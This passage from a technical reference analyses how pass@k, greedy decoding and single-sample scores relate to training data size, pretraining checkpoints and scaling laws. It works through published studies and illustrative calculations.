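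Bangera and Gupta also drew 256 samples for each of 128 problems. Pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of three problems. In their main measurements, the average single-sample score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. Pass@32, measured on 200 problems at all 13 checkpoints, appeared to fall. They call that drop an artifact of small k, but pass@32 is a valid score and can fall while pass@256 rises.

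### Correct greedy answers without added probability

The earlier one-digit example showed that splitting probability among more wrong answers can raise a greedy score by itself. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus the errors were random, and a wrong solution could take about 12 forms on average. In the other, the errors followed one consistent false rule, so each problem had only one wrong form.

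Krestnikov took all the solutions that the corpus generator could have produced for a problem and measured the correct one's share of their total probability. A separate test scored the models' greedy answers to 500 problems.

| Parameters | Correct share, random errors | Correct share, consistent errors | Greedy score, random errors | Greedy score, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
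| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

At the three smaller sizes, the models trained on random errors give the correct solution less probability than those trained on consistent errors, but they have higher greedy scores. With random errors at 12 million parameters, the wrong forms together have 68% of the probability but average only about 6% each, so a correct solution with 32% can easily rank first. With consistent errors, the single wrong form has 54% and usually ranks first.

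As model size increases from 26 to 86 million parameters, the correct share under random errors rises by 15 points, while the greedy score rises by only 2.

This comparison is suggestive but indirect. Krestnikov measured the shares on training problems and the greedy scores on test problems, and the shares leave out any text that the generator couldn't produce. In a cleaner experiment, only the number of false rules in the corpus varied. The correct share was almost the same with one rule (47.9%) as with two (47.8%). But the model preferred the correct solution to one particular wrong solution on 47% of problems with one rule and 79% with two. Krestnikov interpreted this increase as evidence that training favors truth in an earlier version of the paper, but has since withdrawn that interpretation.

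### The gap between pass@16 and pass@1 during pretraining

Single-output scores can also keep rising after success over many attempts has stopped improving. In *MobileLLM-R2*, Zhao, Chang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 2.5-billion-parameter Meta model on 1.2 trillion tokens. At regular checkpoints they tracked pass@16 minus pass@1, which they call the sampling lift. Pass@1 and pass@16 both rose quickly early in training, but later pass@1 kept rising while pass@16 leveled off or fell.

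Held-out loss kept falling. Perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy, fell on the WikiText-2 test set from 16.1 at 200,000 steps to 15.4 at 400,000 and 14.7 at 600,000. At the same checkpoints, the GSM8K score rose from 62.4% to 69.0% and then 77.0%. An evaluator who looked only at these numbers would miss the plateau in pass@16.

Two details limit what we can conclude from this result. The model was trained to match the probabilities of a 30-billion-parameter teacher, so its training loss wasn't the usual cross-entropy on text. Zhao and colleagues also don't specify a sampling temperature when they describe the measure. At a fixed temperature, a sharper distribution would raise pass@1 and lower pass@16, as in the 100-problem example, so sharpening may explain part of the pattern.

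The gap between pass@1 and pass@16 can shrink even when both scores improve. For a single problem, the gap is largest, at 78 points, when p is about 0.17. If p then rises to 0.5, the gap falls to 50 points. The gap is also zero both for a model that solves nothing and for one that solves everything, so interpreting a change in it requires looking at pass@16 itself.

Zhao and colleagues use the gap and 20 benchmark scores to predict how well a checkpoint will use software tools after fine-tuning. They fitted the predictor to checkpoints from before step 500,000, and its predictions tracked the results of later checkpoints. They also report that checkpoints gained little from fine-tuning once the gap had leveled off.

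Their own comparison of three checkpoints gives mixed support for diminishing returns from pretraining. After one stage of fine-tuning, the checkpoints from steps 200,000, 400,000 and 600,000 scored 29.6%, 32.7% and 34.0% on a tool-use benchmark, with the smaller gain coming from the last 200,000 steps. After a further stage they scored 39.7%, 41.1% and 46.8%, with the larger gain coming from those steps.

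### Does greedy decoding hide abilities?

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) claim in *Stochastic CHAOS* that some abilities appear abruptly as models get larger when evaluators use sampling, but disappear when they use only greedy decoding.

With one attempt per problem, greedy decoding usually scored higher than sampling in the measurements above. Dhanakshirur and colleagues and Bangera and Gupta together report 22 pairs of greedy and average single-sample scores. The greedy score is higher in 20 pairs and lower by half a point or less in the other two. Greedy decoding can still miss a model's ability to solve an individual problem.

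The claim is much more plausible with many attempts, as Brown and colleagues' result for Gemma-2B showed. Even so, an abrupt rise under repeated sampling doesn't show that the ability itself appeared abruptly. Suppose that four models of increasing size solve a problem with probability p = 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 per sampled attempt, but all have a greedy score of zero because a wrong answer always ranks first. Their pass@100 scores are 1%, 10%, 63% and over 99.9%. p rises tenfold at every step, even though pass@100 seems to jump. With 10,000 attempts, the smallest model would already reach 63%.

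Joshi and colleagues similarly claim that greedy tests of instruction following on standard prompts miss failures that appear when evaluators both sample repeatedly and reword the prompts. That comparison changes the inputs as well as the decoding, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Their claim that greedy tests underestimate rare harmful outputs has better support, because Angell and colleagues measured this on fixed requests.

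Joshi and colleagues also explain why greedy scores are not perfectly repeatable. A server processes many requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens, such as "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499. The rest of the output may then differ. They cite work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between supposedly identical greedy runs. Repeated runs are therefore needed to check small differences between greedy scores too.

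Evaluators also sometimes use a few failed samples as evidence that a model lacks an ability. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested coding models on recently added or changed functions in Python libraries. They kept a task for a model only if the model failed it without documentation in all three samples at τ = 0.8. On 348 of the tasks they kept for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, its greedy score was 0.3% without documentation and 71.3% with it.

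The documentation clearly helped, but the model may still have had a real chance of solving these tasks without it, despite the 0.3%. A task that the model solves with probability 0.1 per attempt passes the three-failure filter 73% of the time, and five new attempts would have a 41% chance of solving it. Liu and colleagues estimate pass@5 from 20 samples per task. Those samples also give an average single-sample score, which would separate the effect of sampling from the effect of four extra attempts.

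## Experiments that vary the number of training examples

To learn how the number of training examples, n, affects repeated sampling, an experimenter has to train several models that differ only in n and measure each one's failure rate at several values of k. Levi tested the two-tail law this way in simulation, on photographs and on math word problems. The results appear only as plots, which show the direction of each trend clearly but not its size.

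### The simulations

Levi generated data from the regression model itself, fitted the coefficients at many values of n, and measured the slope of each failure curve over one fixed range of k. The held-out error peaked near n = d and then fell as 1/n. For n above d, the failure curves became steeper as n grew, and the effective exponent levelled off near β. Because the simulated data satisfy the model's assumptions, this agreement checks the algebra but not whether real tasks behave the same way.

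### Photographs with disputed labels

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photos in ten classes, and CIFAR-10H adds the labels that many human annotators gave each photo. Levi passed the photos through ResNet-18, a frozen, pretrained image network, and fitted a linear predictor to its 512 output features.

The predictor outputs a number, so Levi numbered the classes from 0 to 9 and computed the mean and variance of the annotators' choices for each photograph. A training label is one Gaussian draw with that variance, centered on the mean divided by 32. As in the theoretical model, each attempt is a fresh draw of the label, and it succeeds if the draw lands within about 0.0016 of the prediction. The plots resemble those from the simulations: the exponent rises with n and then flattens.

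The measure of difficulty is arbitrary because the class numbers are. In the standard numbering, cat is 3, deer is 4 and dog is 5. If annotators split evenly between cat and dog, the mean label is 4, the number for deer, and the variance is 1. An even split between airplane (0) and truck (9) gives a variance of 20.25, although the annotators disagree just as much.

That is also the largest variance possible, so the prediction for even the most disputed photograph matches only about one draw in 3,600. Once k is well above 3,600, failures caused by disputed labels fall exponentially, so a power law cannot continue. Levi gives photographs that everyone labels identically a variance of around one millionth, so a prediction that misses by 0.01 almost never matches a draw. At large k, the remaining failures therefore come from the photographs that people find easiest. Levi acknowledges that the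 difficulty distribution differs from the theoretical one but considers the behavior of the slope robust.

### The GSM8K distillation test

In the third test, the open language model Flan-T5-XL wrote one solution to each GSM8K training question. Levi fine-tuned the much smaller Flan-T5-small on subsets of 10 to 6,309 of these solutions, with one pass over each subset. The training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. Levi scored each student on the GSM8K test questions in two ways:

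- **Greedy error.** The student gives one greedy answer per question, which counts only if a number appears in an explicit "Final answer:" slot. The score is the average squared difference between those numbers and the right answers, after trimming the largest 1% of errors.
- **Failure rate at k.** A sampled answer is correct if its number matches the right one.

As n grew, the greedy error fell modestly. The failure curve became steeper, and its effective exponent rose and then levelled off.

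Levi suggests that with one noisy teacher solution per question, gains can first appear as "increased mass on good answers", with little change in the student's top answer. Pass@k would then improve before greedy accuracy did. This explanation is plausible because the one-digit example earlier in this reference works the same way, but Levi measured neither the probability of correct answers nor greedy accuracy.

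### Problems with the greedy error

Levi uses the greedy error as a proxy for training loss, but the greedy error is a squared error on test questions and has no fixed relation to cross-entropy. A few large errors can dominate it, and Levi notes that large answers make it unstable. Suppose a student answers 100 questions, with 45 right, 50 off by 5 and five off by 1,000. If further training corrects all 50 near misses, greedy accuracy rises from 45% to 95%, but the squared error falls by less than 0.1%. Trimming the worst 1% removes only one of the five large errors.

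The set of readable answers, which are the ones that count, can also change with n. Suppose a student first produces 20 readable answers, 10 of them correct, and later produces 60, 20 of them correct. Its number of correct answers has doubled, but the share of readable answers that are correct has dropped from a half to a third, and the squared error may well have risen. Levi tracked the share of answers that were readable but didn't plot it.

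A modest fall in this score is therefore compatible with a large gain in greedy accuracy, a small one or none.

### Other explanations for the steeper curve

The failure curve is better evidence because it counts correct answers. However, its slope over a fixed range of k can rise and level off simply because training multiplies every p by the same factor. This can happen, for example, if p is initially spread evenly between 0 and 0.01 across the problems, and training multiplies every p by ten, then by ten again.

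| Range of p | Failure rate at k = 10 | Failure rate at k = 100 | Effective exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.01 | 95% | 63% | 0.18 |
| 0 to 0.1 | 62% | 9.9% | 0.80 |
| 0 to 1 | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.96 |

The exponent climbs and flattens, as in Levi's plots, although the hard end of the distribution keeps the same shape. At large enough k, all three curves have an exponent of 1. A student that learns to write its final answer in the required format could produce a similar effect, since that would raise p on nearly every problem. To check, one can slide the curves sideways on the log-log plot. If they line up, training has multiplied the success probabilities by a common factor without changing the shape of the hard end.

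Guessing could also steepen the curve. GSM8K answers are short numbers, and a student that guesses evenly among 50 plausible ones, including the right one, has an 87% chance of giving the right answer at least once in 100 attempts. Learning which numbers are plausible would therefore raise pass@k even if the student got no better at arithmetic. An evaluator could measure this effect by scoring each question's samples against the answer to a different question.

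The number of updates also grew with n. With a batch size of four and one pass over the data, the largest subset gave about 1,600 updates. The smallest, with 10 examples, gave only three, so the student trained on it was nearly the same as the original Flan-T5-small.

### A comparison that would settle it

A better test would score the same checkpoints on held-out cross-entropy, greedy accuracy, average single-sample accuracy and pass@k at several values of k, and count unreadable answers as wrong. If Levi's explanation is right, cross-entropy should fall and both sampled scores should rise at small n, while greedy accuracy barely changes. If greedy accuracy rises just as early, the apparent lag came from using squared error.

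The experimenter would also need a second set of runs in which every student gets the same number of updates. This would require more passes over the smaller subsets, which adds the effects of repetition, so neither design is enough alone.

None of the following studies from 2025 and 2026 reports all four measures for each n, though several supply parts of the comparison.

### More examples at a fixed number of passes

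Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) ran the closest experiment, in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3 on long worked solutions to math problems, varying both the number of distinct examples and the number of passes over them. They tested the resulting models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, and on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

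Each row below quadruples the number of examples from an 8-billion-parameter teacher while holding the number of passes fixed. The scores are averages over the three tests, with k = 16 on AIME and k = 4 on GPQA. The last column is the single-attempt failure rate divided by the failure rate at k, calculated from the published scores.

| Passes | Examples | Average single-sample score | Pass@k | Reduction in failures from k attempts |
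|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,400 → 25,600 | 10.6% → 13.3% | 36.1% → 36.5% | 1.40× → 1.37× |
| 2 | 3,200 → 12,800 | 17.3% → 18.5% | 39.7% → 40.0% | 1.37× → 1.36× |
| 4 | 1,600 → 6,400 | 22.1% → 24.1% | 51.0% → 49.9% | 1.59× → 1.51× |
| 8 | 800 → 3,200 | 25.4% → 33.3% | 53.6% → 64.9% | 1.61× → 1.90× |
| 16 | 400 → 1,600 | 26.1% → 35.5% | 55.0% → 66.6% | 1.64× → 1.93× |
| 32 | 200 → 800 | 24.5% → 30.1% | 51.0% → 63.0% | 1.54× → 1.89× |

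With eight or more passes, extra examples raised both scores and made repeated attempts more effective, as Levi's theory predicts. With one to four passes, the single-sample score rose a little and pass@k hardly moved. If gains usually appeared first under repeated sampling, we would expect pass@k to rise more than the single-sample score in these lightly trained models. This is weak evidence against Levi, though, because a single AIME problem changes the averaged pass@k by about 1.1 points and the single-sample score doesn't come from greedy decoding.

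The quality of the examples also mattered. When a 0.6-billion-parameter teacher generated the solutions, quadrupling their number changed the single-sample score by between −1.4 and +1.6 points and pass@k by between −4.5 and +3.6, with no consistent direction.

Two features of the tests make these numbers harder to interpret. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would achieve about 68% at k = 4. Many of the lightly trained models also left answers unfinished. In a related experiment on general data, Olmo3 saw 51,200 examples once and finished only 31% of its GPQA answers, of which 43% were right. When trained instead for 16 passes over 3,200 examples, it finished 99%, of which 41% were right. Overall accuracy rose from 13% to 40%, mainly because the model had learned to end its answers.

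The same grid allows a comparison of new examples with repeated passes at an equal number of updates. With one pass over 6,400 examples, the single-sample score was 10.6%. Four times as many examples raised it to 13.3%, while four times as many passes raised it to 24.1%. When the starting point was eight passes over 800 examples, adding new examples did better than adding passes (33.3% against 30.1%). A developer whose model has made only one pass may therefore gain more from repetition than from new data.

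Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, likewise found in most of their experiments that one pass over a set of examples did worse than two passes over half of it. They made most of the comparison described above, measuring held-out loss, average single-sample accuracy and pass@64 on the same fine-tuned models. But they used those scores to predict results after reinforcement learning and didn't tabulate pass@64 by n. For Llama3-8B, predictions from held-out loss or pass@64 had rank correlations of about 0.95 with the final results, compared with 0.75 for those from single-sample accuracy. Single-sample accuracy therefore missed differences between models that mattered after reinforcement learning.

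### Studies with part of the comparison

In *ConCuR*, Kong, Wei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter model, to write GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. On the simpler tasks, training on 4,892 examples raised pass@1 from 18% to 58% and pass@10 from 55% to 91%.

Between k = 1 and k = 10, the effective exponent therefore rose from 0.26 for the original model to 0.67 for the trained one. The increase is in the direction Levi predicted, but a uniform rise in p would also produce it, and two points are too few to show a plateau.

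Studies of software agents often report one success rate for each training set size. *SWE-Dev* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model went from resolving 13.0% of issues to 22.8% as its training set grew from 574 to 16,639 recorded agent runs. In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026), increasing the training set from 4,000 to 150,000 code changes raised a 14-billion-parameter model's rate from 42.1% to 49.1%, with most of the gain coming by 32,000. Neither result shows whether the failure rate over many attempts fell faster or slower than the failure rate on a single attempt.

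Other experiments measure only the loss. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares training sets of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 agent runs by held-out cross-entropy, on the grounds that the software around an agent can shift its success rate by 10 points or more. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) tripled the number of new examples for three sizes of the open model Qwen3. After one pass, held-out loss was lower with the larger set in every experiment. The loss began to rise after about two passes over the same data, and adding examples didn't change that number.

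In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), by contrast, the best number of passes depended on n. Models trained on half as many programming problems reached their lowest held-out loss on the third pass instead of the second for one benchmark, and on the second instead of the first for another. Comparing training sets of different sizes after the same number of passes can therefore measure one model at its lowest held-out loss and another before or after it reaches its own.

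## Pass rates across series of pretrained models

Pretraining covers a far wider range of n than fine-tuning experiments do, and several groups have fitted formulas to the success rates of series of pretrained models. In many of these series, the larger models were also trained on more text, so their higher success rates can come from size, data or both.

Below, S is the number of parameters (N in the papers) and C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), roughly 6·S·n. Logarithms are natural.

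### PassUntil

Small models often score zero on a task, and then the score jumps at some larger size. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, suspected that models were improving even while their scores stayed at zero. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a problem until r of them pass, where r is 1 or 2. If that takes K samples, the estimate of p, the chance that a single sample passes, is r/K. Sampling stops at a limit such as 100,000 so that it doesn't run forever on an impossible problem. The result is an average single-sample score with very fine resolution, not a pass@k score.

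Hu and colleagues prove that r/K is the maximum-likelihood estimate of p, but it is biased upward. By this reference's calculation, if p = 0.001, the estimate averages 0.0069 with r = 1 and 0.0020 with r = 2. This happens because a lucky early success can raise the estimate far above p, while bad luck can only lower it toward zero. With r = 1, the bias is proportionally larger for weaker models, which makes progress look slower than it is. For r = 2, the estimate 1/(K − 1) would be unbiased.

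The team trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on code mixed with general text. Where ordinary scores read zero, PassUntil found success rates of around 0.001% that rose steadily with model size. The rise followed what they call the task scaling law:

score = exp(−c·S^(−a))

Their argument for this form starts from the loss on one correct answer. If every token's loss falls as the same power of S and has no floor, the loss on the whole answer falls as that power too. The answer's probability is e raised to the negative of that loss. The argument assumes that one correct answer is much more probable than the rest. Hu and colleagues point out that most problems have several correct answers, and that a model can write the same string in different tokens. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can encode "123" as one, two or three tokens.

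A smooth law of this kind can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a = 0.3 and the smallest model scores 0.0045%. Models 10, 100 and 1,000 times larger then score 0.7%, 8% and 28%. On a test of 100 questions with one sample each, the two smallest models would probably each answer zero or one correctly.

To test the law, the team fitted it to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the score of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. They did this once with the average score and once problem by problem.

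| Task and series | Measured score | Error, fit to the average | Error, fit to each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | +21% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19% |

The 0.05% error on code that the paper advertises is the best of four results. Some of that accuracy must be luck, because the measured score itself rests on one or two successes per problem. The fits to individual problems also relied on the loss, because small models never solved some of the hard problems. Hu and colleagues used easier problems to relate the loss on the reference answer to the success rate, then predicted the large model's loss on the hard problems and converted it to a success rate.

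Every model was trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so n grew from about 0.6 billion to 48 billion tokens as S grew. The law therefore describes the combined effect of size and data, and doesn't show how more data would affect a model of fixed size.

Some tasks were still unpredictable at fine resolution. On five of eight tasks with deliberately odd patterns in the prompt, scores rose faster than the law predicts. The other three couldn't be classified because the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 samples. Hu and colleagues suggest that a larger model may have several internal mechanisms for solving a task, and that the better one takes over as models grow. They show only that a curve based on this idea fits well on 20 questions per task.

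### Pythia checkpoints and three laws for pass@k

OpenAI had already fitted a law of this form, with compute in place of size, to much smaller training runs to forecast GPT-4's performance. Schaeffer and colleagues extended it to many attempts in their 2025 paper on pretraining scaling laws. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with up to eight checkpoints from each model's training on 300 billion tokens. They aimed to draw between 32,000 and a million samples for each of 128 GSM8K problems, with more for the weaker models.

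They fitted three laws, and let every constant depend on k:

- **Compute:** −log pass@k = E + A·C^(−a)
- **Parameters and tokens:** −log pass@k = E + A/S^a + B/n^b
- **Reference likelihood:** −log pass@k = E + A·(−log R)^a, where R is the average probability that the model gives to the benchmark's reference solutions

In the compute law, the floor E falls from about 2 at k = 1 to zero by about k = 100. The exponent a rises from about 0.12 to 0.33, though the paper gives the higher value for k = 100 in one place and for k = 10,000 in another. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that more attempts turn the relation into a pure power law and make pass rates respond more steeply to compute.

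The floor of 2 is better read as a feature of the curve over Pythia's range than as a real limit. A real floor of 2 would cap pass@1 at e^(−2), or 14%, however much compute a developer used, but the 2.5-billion-parameter model that Zhao and colleagues pretrained scored 77% on the same benchmark.

### How much of the steepening is arithmetic

When success is rare on every problem, k attempts multiply the pass rate by about k. Then

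−log pass@k ≈ −log p − log k

where p is the average single-attempt success probability. More attempts subtract the same amount from every model's value, and that alone changes the fit. First the subtraction eats up the floor, which would reach zero at about k = 7. The fit doesn't allow a negative floor, so beyond that point the power law itself has to become steeper. For instance, suppose a weak model has a value of 10 and a strong one has 4, a ratio of 2.5. At k = 10 the values are 7.7 and 1.7, a ratio of 4.5. The line between them on a log-log plot is steeper, although the models are the same.

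At larger k the strong models solve most problems and the approximation fails. The table below, calculated for this reference, shows how large the effect can be. The calculation takes the average p from the published fit at k = 1 and spreads p across problems with a Beta distribution. The parameter α, which describes the hard end, is fixed at 0.5, so training raises the average p without changing how the failure rate falls at very large k.

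| k | Pass@k at 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs | Pass@k at 2 × 10²² FLOPs | Compute exponent between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 1.7% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.03% | 14% | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.3% | 53% | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 22% | 95% | 0.29 |

The exponent more than triples, starting at 0.08 rather than 0.12 because the calculation does not fit a floor. The last value depends on α. It is 0.22 when α = 0.35 and rises to 0.33, the published figure, when α = 0.6. Arithmetic can therefore explain most, and possibly all, of the published rise.

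In Levi's theory, training steepens the failure curve by removing hard problems. The rising compute exponent is consistent with this, but it is equally consistent with no change at the hard end of the difficulty distribution. Estimating α separately at each checkpoint would test this directly, and Schaeffer and colleagues probably drew enough samples to do so, at least for the stronger models.

### The token term and the reference solutions

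The second law has a separate term for training tokens, B/n^b, so it is the most relevant of the three to the effect of n. It fits all the checkpoints more closely than the compute law does, but its error on the model trained with the most compute is comparatively large.

Schaeffer and colleagues take the values of n from checkpoints saved partway through a run, when the learning rate (the size of each update) was still high. Models usually improve as the learning rate comes down at the end, so a checkpoint at 100 billion tokens is probably worse than a model whose whole schedule was planned for 100 billion. The token term, which is meant to estimate the effect of data, therefore also includes an effect of the learning rate. They acknowledge that controlled runs would be better.

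The law is also additive, so at a given k, doubling n lowers −log pass@k by the same amount at every model size. If a developer always splits compute between size and data in the best way, the compute law follows from this one, with

1/a = 1/(size exponent) + 1/(token exponent)

If the exponents for model size and training data are both 0.5, the compute exponent is 0.25, because each doubling of compute has to be split between the two. Avoidable loss rises slowly at first as the split moves away from the best one. If both exponents are 0.3, a model ten times too large for its compute budget has only 25% more avoidable loss. Pythia's models as a group departed widely from the best split, since they all trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which is 25 tokens per parameter for the largest and over 20,000 for the smallest.

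The third law replaces resources with a property of the trained model, the probability R that it gives to reference solutions. Fitting this law only to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the largest gave nearly the same constants as the full fit, while the other two laws needed models within a factor of about 100 of the largest. Schaeffer and colleagues found this stability surprising, because a model can reach the right answer by a huge number of routes and the reference solution is only one of them.

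R differs from the held-out loss because it averages the probabilities themselves, whereas cross-entropy averages log probabilities. The few most probable solutions therefore dominate R. Suppose a model gives two solutions probabilities of e^(−20) and e^(−60). If training raises the second to e^(−40), the average loss per solution falls from 40 nats to 30, but R hardly changes. The dominance of the most probable solutions may partly explain why R tracks pass@k, since a weak model's pass rate also comes mostly from its easiest problems. It would also explain why this law predicts slightly worse than the others at large k, where the score depends on harder problems.

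All three laws predicted the 12-billion-parameter model about equally well. For the compute law at k = 1 and k = 100, the error settled at around 10% of −log pass@k, which can be a much larger error in the pass rate itself. If true pass@1 is 1.7%, a 10% error allows predictions from 1.1% to 2.5%. At k = 10,000 the relative error was larger, but it has little effect on the pass rate because −log pass@k is close to zero. Even a 100% error would turn a pass rate of 95% into 90%. The third law also needs the model's R, so forecasting a model that doesn't exist yet requires forecasting R first. These results all come from one benchmark and one family of models.

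### Train-to-Test laws

Roberts and colleagues use formulas of this kind, their Train-to-Test laws, to choose the model size and number of training tokens that give the best pass@k when training compute and inference compute are both fixed. An attempt takes about 2·S FLOPs per token, where S is the number of parameters, so smaller models can make more attempts. With a budget of 2 billion FLOPs per token, a model with 37 million parameters gets 27 attempts and one with 901 million gets about one.

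They fitted two formulas to 106 checkpoints with 5 million to 901 million parameters, trained on 50 million to 120 billion tokens. When they trained models themselves, they matched the learning-rate schedule to each run's token count, which avoids the problem with Pythia's intermediate checkpoints. The eight tasks were four public benchmarks and four sets of 1,000 simple questions written by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

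The first formula is additive:

average of −log pass@k = E + A/S^a + B/n^b + G/k^g

The average here is over problems, after taking the logarithm of each one's success probability. (Schaeffer and colleagues average first and take the logarithm afterward.)

Because the last term contains only k, the formula implies that extra attempts help every model equally. Going from 1 attempt to 100 lowers the left side by the same amount for good and bad models, so it multiplies a typical success probability by the same factor. That can't hold in general. On a problem with p = 0.5, more attempts can at most double the success probability, while on one with p = 0.001, 100 attempts multiply it by 95. The formula also implies that a poorly trained model keeps failing after unlimited attempts, even if it has some chance on every problem. It works best when success is rare, because the probability of success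 in k attempts is then about kp, and its negative log is the sum of a training term, −log p, and an attempts term, −log k.

The second formula lets the two interact, because the predicted loss sets the Beta distribution of p. Training can then change the benefit of further attempts, as it does in Levi's theory. However, n affects pass@k only through the predicted loss. Two models with the same predicted loss get identical pass@k curves, even if one is large and briefly trained and the other is small and trained on far more text. The formula therefore can't show whether data affects repeated sampling in a way that size doesn't.

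Both formulas recommend much smaller models trained on far more tokens than the usual rule of about 20 per parameter, and the Beta formula goes further in that direction. If the answering budget is F, then k = F/(2S), and the last term of the additive formula becomes G·(2S/F)^g, which grows with S. A larger model uses more compute per attempt and so gets fewer attempts, which would shift the recommendation even with no interaction. The shift is therefore not evidence that more data makes attempts more effective. Levi's budget rule, by contrast, divides a single budget between training and attempts and takes the compute per attempt as given.

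Roberts and colleagues checked the laws by fitting them to 85 existing checkpoints and predicting the results of 21 new ones (one passage says 16) trained on far more tokens per parameter. The relative error was 2.8% for the additive formula and 8.4% for the Beta formula, and both were somewhat too optimistic. These figures don't show that the additive formula is better, because it predicts −log pass@k, while the Beta formula predicts the pass rate itself. If −log pass@k is 4, an error of 2.8% changes the pass rate by about 12%.

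They also compared real models at equal training compute and equal answering compute. On every task, the best of the new models beat the best of the conventionally trained ones. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage, a 37-million-parameter model reached 49.9% and a 455-million-parameter one 27.3%. The advantage survived fine-tuning on the three tasks that have training data:

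| Task | Before: small model, more tokens | Before: larger model | After: small model, more tokens | After: larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 1.40% | 0.30% | 2.6% | 0.38% |
| SciQ | 1.20% | 0.22% | 66.8% | 57.6% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.14% | 0.07% | 8.2% | 3.4% |

This fine-tuning computed the loss on the answers only. Including the questions in the loss also favored the small models. After fine-tuning, the formulas still gave a higher recommended ratio of tokens to parameters than the usual rule, but by a smaller margin.

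The OpenBookQA result before fine-tuning shows that the small model's advantage comes from making more attempts, in this case 24 times as many as the larger model. The small model had 37 million parameters and was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter, while the larger had 901 million parameters and about five tokens for each. If success was rare on every question, the small model succeeded on about 0.05% of attempts and the larger one on about 0.27%, or roughly five times as often.

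The pass rates are oddly low for multiple-choice tests, on which guessing among four options would score 25%. This is apparently because Roberts and colleagues drew no samples and instead calculated pass@k from the probability that a model gives to the exact text of the correct answer. A correct answer worded differently would count as a failure. This would also explain the leap on SciQ, since fine-tuning teaches a model the style of the expected answers. The method limits what the study can show about loss and success, because p is then just the loss on the reference answer in another form, and a lower loss on that answer raises pass@k by definition.

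### Does held-out loss predict success on tasks?

The strongest reason for doubt comes from *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, by Lourie, Hu (a different Hu) and Cho (2025). They plotted scores against held-out loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read or showed no trend.

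The 39% describes one set of tasks and one collection of models, and is not a success rate for scaling laws in general. A task counts as a failure if its scores stay flat and then climb, even though the models improve on it. The tasks use ordinary scores, many from multiple-choice questions. Multiple-choice scores depend on which option ranks first, and therefore on how probability moves among the wrong options, as the one-digit example showed. The study has no data on pass@k.

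Its other two findings are harder to dismiss. First, the choice of held-out text can reverse a conclusion about which models do better at equal loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, on the question-answering test CoQA. The RedPajama models did better at equal loss on C4 text, but the C4 models did better at equal loss on program code. Second, scores on the same task can follow different trends in different laboratories. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but improved cleanly in those of another group, which used a different number of answer choices. The paper shows clearly different trends for three of the ten tasks that the two groups shared.

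A more optimistic result came in December 2025 from researchers at Apple. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports on 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and 12 benchmarks. With 20 tokens per parameter and a correction for guessing, accuracy followed

−log(accuracy) = A·C^(−a)

The researchers fitted this to the runs that used less compute, then predicted the results of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points on GSM8K, the worst case.

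This is called a direct law because it predicts accuracy from compute without first predicting the loss. The usual two-stage method predicts the loss from compute, then accuracy from the loss. In a comparison, the two-stage methods had average relative errors of 6.4% and 6.7%, against 2.0% for the direct law, even though one of them fitted the existing data almost as well. The two-stage methods probably did worse because a small error in the predicted loss grows when a second curve converts that loss to accuracy.

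Held-out loss on several kinds of text still explained over 95% of the variation in accuracy across the same models. But this is less impressive than it looks, because the models span a huge range of compute, and almost any two measures that improve with compute will correlate. The correlation wouldn't help a developer choose between two models trained with the same compute. It also depended on the training data. In models trained on C4 alone, scores on general questions still rose with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed at chance.

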